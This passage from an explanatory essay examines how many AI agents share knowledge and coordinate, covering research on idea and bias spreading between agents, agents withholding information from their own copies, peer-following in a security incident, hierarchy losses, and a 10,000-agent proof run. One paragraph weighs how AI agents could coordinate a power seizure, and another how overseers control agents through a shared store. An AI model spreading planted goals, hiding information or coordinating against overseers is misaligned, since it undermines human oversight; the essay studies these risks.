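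Suppose an engineer added a line to the common prompt telling agents to give more weight to a colleague who disagrees with the rest. This would help in the hidden-profile test, where the lone dissenter has the decisive fact. But with the scouts, the dissenter is the liar, and the line would lead the agent to believe it. Telling agents to be more skeptical would have the opposite effects. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can solve both problems.

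A better rule might consider who was in a position to know. When several scouts have reported on the same route, a report that contradicts two others is less credible. In the emergency example, only one agent knows about the dam, so the others' silence is no evidence against its report. Agents could apply this rule if each statement came with a record of what its author had observed. Mythos 5 did best on the hidden-profile test and held up well against the lying scout, so an agent can do well at both.

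### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

Agents can also converge when they have no evidence for either option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose again. The prompt gave no reason to prefer either opinion.

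Let $m$ be the difference between the shares of agents with the first and second opinions. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\bigr].$$

The researchers call $\beta$ the *majority force*. If 60% of the agents hold the first opinion, $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, an agent then chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority barely grows. With $\beta = 3.5$, it does 80% of the time, and the lead grows quickly. The group can reach full agreement within a reasonable time only if $\beta$ is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

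The majority force was stronger in more capable models and usually weaker in larger groups. The estimated limit on the size of a group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models are now old, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones would agree in even larger groups.

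This tendency would be useful if the billing copies had to choose between `balance_due` and `amount_due`, since either name works as long as they all use it. But the experiment had no right answer. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that it also left out memory, rewards and unequal information, and that De Marzo doesn't take it as evidence that agents can work together on complex tasks. When agents have seen each other's choices, their agreement is poor evidence that the choice is correct, because even a unanimous vote by 1,000 agents may reflect little more than one option's small early lead.

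### Unwanted behavior in shared text

Text that one agent leaves for others can change their goals as well as their beliefs. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an idea and instructions to spread it, then observed whether other agents adopted it and passed it on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. In another, agents met in pairs and lost their contexts after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files.

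Some ideas spread through both groups. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, such as a concern for whales. More capable models tended to be more resistant, with exceptions, and agents without a task were especially susceptible. Ideas often became vaguer as agents retold them, which limited how far the original content spread. Agents that had picked up an idea were much more likely to pass it on if it was in a file that the harness loaded into their system prompt. This is a good reason not to let agents rewrite their own standing instructions. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited.

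A warning may not help if the text contains nothing suspicious. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) showed that a bias can pass from agent to agent through text that appears unrelated to it. In chains of six small agents, the bias weakened at each step but was sometimes still measurable in the last one. The practical effect was small. In a chain of three, messages chosen to make agents more or less truthful changed their accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points.

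During the 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, an agent treated what its peers did as a reason for its own actions, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. When agents are copies of one model, a peer's behavior is weak evidence that an action is acceptable, because the peer may have reached the same conclusion from the same notes.

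### What the remedies cost in unity

Every safeguard against shared errors also makes it harder for agents to share knowledge. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, studies this trade-off in simulated teams where an attacker controls one agent. Some shared statements need less protection than others. Agents can copy a function's name freely because it only has to be the same everywhere, but a claim that the function leaves out tax needs more protection because it has to be true.

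Recording sources reduces unity the least. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking where claims come from, because agents store unverified claims and later treat repetition as support. If every use of the tax claim pointed back to the original note, the fourth billing agent could see that the claim had one source, not three. The records add only a few tokens to each message. But they can't expose an error that comes from shared weights. If three copies all guessed dollars, the records would correctly list them as three separate sources.

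Checking a claim before it enters the shared store stops more errors but causes a delay, which DeLM's agents avoid by publishing unchecked findings. Another copy of the model may also repeat the original mistake when it checks the claim. Running `balance_due` on an invoice with a known total is safer because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A team could require such a test for claims that many agents will rely on and let the rest through labeled as unchecked.

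A separate reviewer that hasn't read the discussion can't copy errors from it. Discussion can remove disagreement without removing error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had agents debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error common to all the copies hardly changed. Agents that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as those that debated. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. But an isolated reviewer doesn't know the reasons behind a decision. It might reject code that keeps the name `total_due` for one customer's export program, because it never saw the note explaining why.

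There is only weak evidence that using different models solves the problems of shared weights. Kohli's nine judges already came from seven families. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way.

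Accuracy can matter more than independence. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of faults get past both. Replacing one with a reviewer from another model family lowers the correlation to 0.26, but if the new reviewer misses 20% of faults, 5.1% get past both. A mixed team also can't share one prompt cache, and its members may be less likely to choose the same names and formats when none are specified.

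Using a different model makes more sense when the danger is that a behavior will spread, since some models resisted ideas that others adopted. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family for this reason. A monitor doesn't need to share the workers' plans or write compatible code, so using a different model for it does little to weaken the team's coordination.

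## Whether context management could hold a very large organization together

Cursor ran several hundred agents at a time. Arguments about powerful AI often assume a million or more agents, working together better than the people in any human company. Most of these arguments concern future models, so the failures of today's AI teams don't refute them. But the agents would still have to get facts from one context into another. Long before language models existed, economists and computer scientists worked out why this gets harder as a group grows.

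### The case for unity

In a 2010 paper on human minds copied into computers, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a group of near-identical programs with one goal a "copy clan", and says it would avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper human groups. Bostrom also suggests that a billion copies could regularly synchronize their databases, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes "spurs", copies that split off from a worker for one short task and then end. A spur needs little briefing because it starts with all of the original's memories.

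Bostrom's proposal would not work with context windows alone. If each of a billion copies wrote 1,000 tokens an hour, the hourly update would be a trillion tokens, a million times what a million-token window can hold. Each copy could search the update but not read all of it.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with AIs in every job, each as capable as the best human in that role. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and relies on filtered reports. Copies of an AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. The company could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Patel expects such a firm to have no *principal-agent problem*, the conflict that arises when employees pursue their own interests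 instead of the firm's.

The second part of Patel's case is merging, in which a central "mega-Sundar" would constantly create specialized copies and reabsorb what they learned, through summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to the weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but suggests in a footnote that a narrow channel might be useful because it forces the sender to compress information into insights. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

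Copying the leader gives every office the same judgment but not the same information. If 30,000 copies each read a different set of reports, they can make sensible decisions that are incompatible with each other, so somebody still has to combine what they know.

Mega-Sundar could afford to read everything. If 200,000 workers each wrote a million tokens a day, reading all of it once at GPT-6 Astra's price would cost $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year, well under the $100 billion a year that Patel considers a reasonable budget for the leader's thinking. But each day's text would fill 200,000 context windows of a million tokens each, so mega-Sundar would itself consist of many instances, which would need some way to stay in agreement.

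Merging knowledge through the weights would avoid this, because knowledge stored there takes up no room in the context. But it requires a model that can learn reliably from new experience while it works. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". The teams of AI instances that Anthropic, Cursor and others have described share what they learn during a job as text, and there is only weak evidence that passing internal states works better.

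### Do more agents add intelligence or only speed?

Even a perfectly united group might not be much more intelligent than its members. The futurist Ramez Naam makes this argument about self-improving AI in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He concludes from the experiments so far that extra agents help finish work sooner but help much less with solving harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. When Naam extrapolates to a billion agents, the gains assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the experiments.

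Returns from adding agents can shrink quickly, as the earlier formula for the best of many attempts shows. With $N$ independent agents, the best score is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, which is 3.0 for 100 agents, 5.3 for a million and 6.4 for a billion. Going from a million agents to a billion therefore raises the best score by little more than one standard deviation.

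Agents that build on each other's results could do better than this, as Wang and colleagues' forum teams did on most of their tasks. ScaleMAS kept improving up to 128 agents. Nobody can tell from such small groups what a billion agents would achieve. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than is ideal, and leaves open whether groups can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that continued self-improvement might require.

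The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished the essay, found the argument interesting but wasn't sure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. One could also accept Naam's evidence but reply that most of a large company's work, such as sending invoices, answering customers and fixing ordinary faults, isn't at the limit of anyone's intelligence. A million agents could do a million such tasks at once. Diminishing returns on the hardest problems would limit how clever such an organization could be, but not how much ordinary work it could do, which depends on how well it coordinates.

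Others expect large groups to be powerful without being unified. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that human-level AI may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model. They see these agents and people as forming a network that somebody has to orchestrate and govern. Patel's firm would instead run largely as the product of a single mind.

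### How much intent survives a hierarchy

The economist Oliver Williamson modeled in 1967 how leaders lose control as a firm adds levels of management. Suppose each level passes on a fraction $\alpha$ of the leaders' intent, and each manager has $s$ subordinates. With $L$ levels of managers, the firm has $s^L$ workers, and their useful output is proportional to

$$(\alpha s)^L.$$

A million agents in groups of ten need six levels of managers. If each manager passes on a fraction $\alpha = 0.95$ of the intent it receives, $0.95^6$, or about 74%, reaches the workers. Groups of 100 need only three levels, so about 86% reaches them. The larger groups do better as long as each manager still passes on more than $0.95^2$, or about 90%. A manager with 100 subordinates might pass on less than that, since its context has less room for each of them.

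Facts also have to travel upward. If each of six levels loses 5% of a worker's discovery on the way up and 5% of the resulting decision on the way down, 54% survives the round trip.

Despite these losses, adding a level still raises total output whenever $\alpha s$ is above 1. But output per worker falls, and eventually another level costs more than it contributes. Suppose every agent, including managers, costs one dollar, and a worker that follows the leaders' intent perfectly produces two dollars' worth of work. The table gives the most profitable size for an organization with groups of ten.

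| Intent passed on at each level | Levels of managers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 100 |
| 90% | 5 | 100,000 |
| 95% | 11 | 100 billion |

A difference of 15 percentage points per level changes the best size from a small office to an organization larger than the human population. The table treats lost intent only as waste, but when parts of the work depend on one another, a worker that misunderstands its brief can also ruin others' work, which would make the best size smaller.

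The 95% is an assumption. The nearest measurements come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' work on compaction, where summaries preserved 17% of users' constraints on average. When an extractor kept a separate list of constraints, over 90% were preserved. A summary that an agent writes for itself is not the same as a brief for a subordinate, but if each level preserved 90% of the intent, 53% would survive six levels. At 17% per level, less than 1% would survive three.

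Such losses in human firms come partly from self-interest. Managers hide bad news, defend their budgets and compete for promotion. Copies of one model have no careers to protect, so Patel is probably right that much of this would disappear. But it would not disappear automatically. Anthropic's three instances fought over a program because their prompts conflicted, and when Jha and colleagues rewarded agents individually, the agents withheld information from their own copies. An organization that judged each branch by its own results could recreate office politics among identical agents.

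But Williamson's model doesn't depend on self-interest. It drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people reproduced a story or drawing from the previous person's version. The material changed drastically after a few steps, though nobody meant to distort it. Language models can copy text exactly, but a manager that condenses 100 reports into one must leave things out. Agents read much faster than people, so time limits them less, but context windows still limit how much a manager can consider at once.

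A common prompt gives every AI copy the leaders' exact words without passing them through managers. Human firms mostly lack an equivalent, because an executive can email the whole staff but can't make everyone read the email before each decision. The prompt has room for general aims and rules, but not for a million individual assignments, so the details of what leaders want still have to pass through the hierarchy.

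A copy can also take over another instance's whole context. Suppose a worker has 80,000 tokens of history and has sent its manager a 500-token report. The manager can start a new instance with the full history and question it about anything the report left out. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, reading the history costs about 80 cents. The new instance resembles one of Hanson's spurs. This method could recover much of what handoffs lose, provided the manager suspects something is missing and knows which of a million workers to ask.

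### Hayek and knowledge on the spot

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued that central planners could never direct an economy efficiently, because much of the knowledge they would need concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shopkeeper may know that a certain truck usually returns half empty, or that a regular customer likes peppermint ice cream. Such knowledge is often hard to put into words and can be out of date by the time it reaches the center.

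Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to weaken this argument, because it turns more local knowledge into data and lets headquarters process more of it. In their model, a firm has $N$ local managers, and headquarters can process information about the assets of $K$ of them. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and $a$ the share of that value a manager could achieve alone. Central control is then better whenever

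$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,a\right).$$

With 1,000 managers and $a = 0.2$, the model guarantees that central control is better if headquarters can process information about all of them and coordination multiplies the value of effort by at least about 1.2. If headquarters can process information about only 100 managers, the factor has to be at least 12. Central control might still be better at a lower factor, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

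Part of the model concerns motivation. Human managers work harder when they own what they work with, but this hardly applies to copies trained to share a goal. The limit on how much headquarters can process still applies, and it is the same limit that restricts mega-Sundar.

Firms centralized decisions this way long before language models. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used forecasts of customer traffic to plan when each store would mix dough, which cookies it would bake and when it would hand out free samples. Store managers had to carry out the plan. This worked because the relevant local facts were mostly numbers that a store could send to headquarters.

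AI agents can transfer even more of their local knowledge. A human shopkeeper can't hand over decades of experience, but nearly everything that distinguishes one copy of a model from another is text in its context. Hayek's point about knowledge that people can't articulate therefore largely doesn't apply to copies, but his point that no single mind can have all the facts at once still applies. In the billing example, nobody at the center knew which other agents needed the function's new name.

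Local decisions are also faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a rover on Mars must act on its own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, and that even an economy run entirely by AI would keep meeting situations nobody had planned for. They still expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, and they expect AI to bring much more centralization overall, which supports Patel's expectation of larger firms.

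### Why messages can't guarantee joint action

Some decisions require more than shared facts. Suppose two agents run separate parts of the billing program and must switch from dollars to cents at the same moment. If only one switches, customers receive bills that are wrong by a factor of 100. The agents communicate over a network that sometimes loses messages.

One agent sends another the message "switch at noon". It can't tell whether the message arrived, so it waits for a confirmation. The second agent sends one but can't tell whether that arrived, so it needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on. The agents lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1990 that agents can't gain common knowledge through unreliable messages, however many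 they exchange.

The billing agents can't be certain of switching together. To prove this, suppose a procedure guarantees that either both switch or neither does. Of all the cases in which they switch, take the one with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender would switch even if the network had lost the message. By the guarantee, the receiver would then switch too. Both would therefore switch with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of case. The only exception is a procedure under which they switch without receiving any messages.

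In practice, agents can make the risk small. If the network loses 1% of messages independently, sending an instruction three times leaves a one-in-a-million chance that a given agent misses it. With a million recipients, the chance that at least one misses it is still 63%. Sending it five times reduces this to about one in 10,000. Repetition doesn't help when a broken cable stops every message. It is often better to avoid the need for simultaneous action. For example, if the billing program labeled every amount as dollars or cents, each part could switch whenever it was ready.

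The theorem limits only the common knowledge that agents can gain through messages. If they are all given the same prompt and know that they are, its contents can be common knowledge from the start. Training can have a similar effect. If their clocks were accurate enough, a million copies could all follow a rule such as "use cents from January 1" without exchanging messages, but they could not be certain of changing that date together once work had started.

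### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest well-known test of many agents on one problem took place in September 2026, when about 10,000 agents worked for roughly 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether smooth fluid motion under these equations could break down in three dimensions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, and the proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof.

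Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. That many tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI used an unreleased internal model.

On average, each of 10,000 agents would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about one every 20 minutes. Each agent wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so the agents apparently spent most of their effort working alone and reported occasionally, much like workers that return handoffs.

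The agents can't all have read every message. At 300 tokens each, the messages would total 810 million tokens, hundreds of times what a million-token window can hold. Something must have selected what each agent read, whether it was a search tool, a hierarchy, separate channels or the agents themselves. OpenAI's totals don't show which it was, or how many of the messages were useful.

*OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes the work in more detail. The proof had to satisfy many conditions at once. A flow might break down as required but leave forces that the rest of the construction couldn't balance. Adjusting the flow to fix this could violate another condition, and some approaches failed only after dozens of promising steps. According to the article, some agents searched for suitable flows, some tested ranges of parameters, some looked for smaller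 results to use in the proof, and others worked out why an approach had failed. Later searches could then avoid the same problems. The article doesn't attribute this description to OpenAI, so it may be partly a reconstruction.

If the description is right, the swarm shared a record of failures that worked like the FAIL entries in DeLM's log, so it did more than make 10,000 separate attempts. The run can't show how much this sharing contributed, because OpenAI did not repeat it with agents that couldn't communicate.

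A dispute over credit makes the comparison even harder. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI started its search after hearing rumors of a solution. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out, but thinks unlikely, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, the agents may have got some of what they needed from their training and not from one another.

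### Why a proof is easier than a company

The swarm solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so a group of this size can do valuable work together. But several features of the task made unity less important than it would be for other tasks.

The goal fit into a short, exact statement that every agent could have in its context, so no hierarchy had to interpret it. A result that an agent proved in the third hour was also still true in the eightieth, so an agent that read it late lost time but wasn't misled. But a company's prices, customers and software change while its agents work, so old entries in a shared store can cause harm.

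Lean could also check the finished proof without relying on the agents' judgment, and would have rejected a mistake even if all 10,000 copies had agreed on it. Patel, drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, concedes that a firm's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. But that measure is much less precise than a proof check. Profits arrive months later and reflect thousands of decisions at once, so it is hard to tell from them which agent was wrong.

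The greatest difference may be the cost of individual failures. In a search, one success is enough, and failed attempts cost only tokens. Suppose each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1-in-5,000 chance of finding the solution. The chance that at least one finds it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{10000} \approx 86\%.$$

Now suppose each agent in a company has the same small chance of doing irreversible damage, such as deleting customers' records. The chance that at least one does so is also 86%. Adding agents raises both probabilities. The Navier–Stokes proof was probably not the work of one lucky agent, but mistakes in a search are still easy to discard.

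An attempt to seize power would be harder to coordinate than a company. The agents would have to act in the right order while their opponents reacted, and they could not test the whole plan in advance. One agent that acted too early or reported the plan could expose all the others. Secrecy would also limit how often the agents could communicate, just when changing circumstances gave them more to tell one another. A swarm's success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it could carry out such a plan, though it does suggest that a swarm could solve self-contained technical parts, such as finding flaws in software.

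### Losing the store or the orchestrator

A company that runs on one shared store depends on it more than all but a few human organizations depend on a single office. If the connection fails, the agents still have their contexts and can keep working, but they can no longer check which tasks others have claimed or which facts have changed. Agents with a full copy of a Git repository can continue on their own branches and merge later, though the risk of conflicts grows as they do, while agents that read and write only to a central memory store may have to stop.

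A missing orchestrator is easier to replace than a missing chief executive. Any copy with the right permissions can load the saved plan and the list of open tasks, as Gas Town's replacement workers do. But if the network splits, each part might appoint its own replacement. Engineers prevent this by requiring a leader to have the approval of a majority of the servers that hold the plan. If there are five servers, a leader needs at least three, so there can't be two leaders at once. This keeps the organization united, but agents that can reach only two of the servers have to wait.

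Corrupted information is more dangerous than missing information, because agents may not notice the corruption. In a hierarchy where each manager directs ten agents, a corrupted manager at the lowest level misleads ten workers, and one at the top can mislead a million. A false entry in a common prompt can reach every agent without passing through a manager who might object. Engineers can restore the old text from version histories, but they can't recall payments or emails that agents have already sent.

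Having several orchestrators check one another helps against independent faults. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that a group of at least $3f + 1$ members can reach agreement without signed messages even if $f$ of them behave arbitrarily. Ten orchestrators could therefore tolerate three faulty ones. But if all ten are copies of one model and read the same convincing falsehood, they may all fail at once. Digital signatures can stop an outsider from posting false orders, but they can't stop a genuine orchestrator that has been misled from doing so.

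This dependence helps human overseers, because whoever controls the store can inspect the agents' plans, delay their instructions or cut them off from one another. This works only if the agents have no substitute for the store. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied left notes for each other on a public wiki, so overseers would have to consider every page that several agents can read and edit.

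### What common training could replace

Agents that lose their shared memory still have the same weights, so they have the same general knowledge, much the same habits and, if training worked as intended, the same final goals. They will often choose the same names and formats without consulting each other. A group cut off from the rest could keep serving customers by familiar rules, as the staff of a remote branch office might.

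Such agreement becomes less likely to hold as decisions accumulate. Suppose two groups of copies lose contact while building parts of one program, and independently make the same choice 90% of the time. The chance that all their choices match is 35% after ten decisions and 0.5% after 50. In practice, the match rate depends on how much the choices resemble situations from training. McEntire's eight agents produced incompatible interfaces at every boundary, and none of Muku's pairs produced working code when the two partners didn't know about each other.

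Developers could also train agents to follow a rule when they lose contact. The agents might finish reversible tasks, avoid changing anything that others use, record what they do and wait for instructions before taking any irreversible step. Since every copy would have the same rule, each could predict roughly how the others would behave. This would limit the damage from a separation, but would also halt much of the work.

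Regular retraining along the lines of Patel's merging could move more knowledge from the store into the weights. It suits facts that last, such as how a company's software works or which methods have failed. If Google retrained its agents every 30 days, its agents could use these facts without looking them up. But if somebody renamed a function the day after training, the new name would be missing from the weights for the next 29 days, and every copy that called the function would need the new name in its context.
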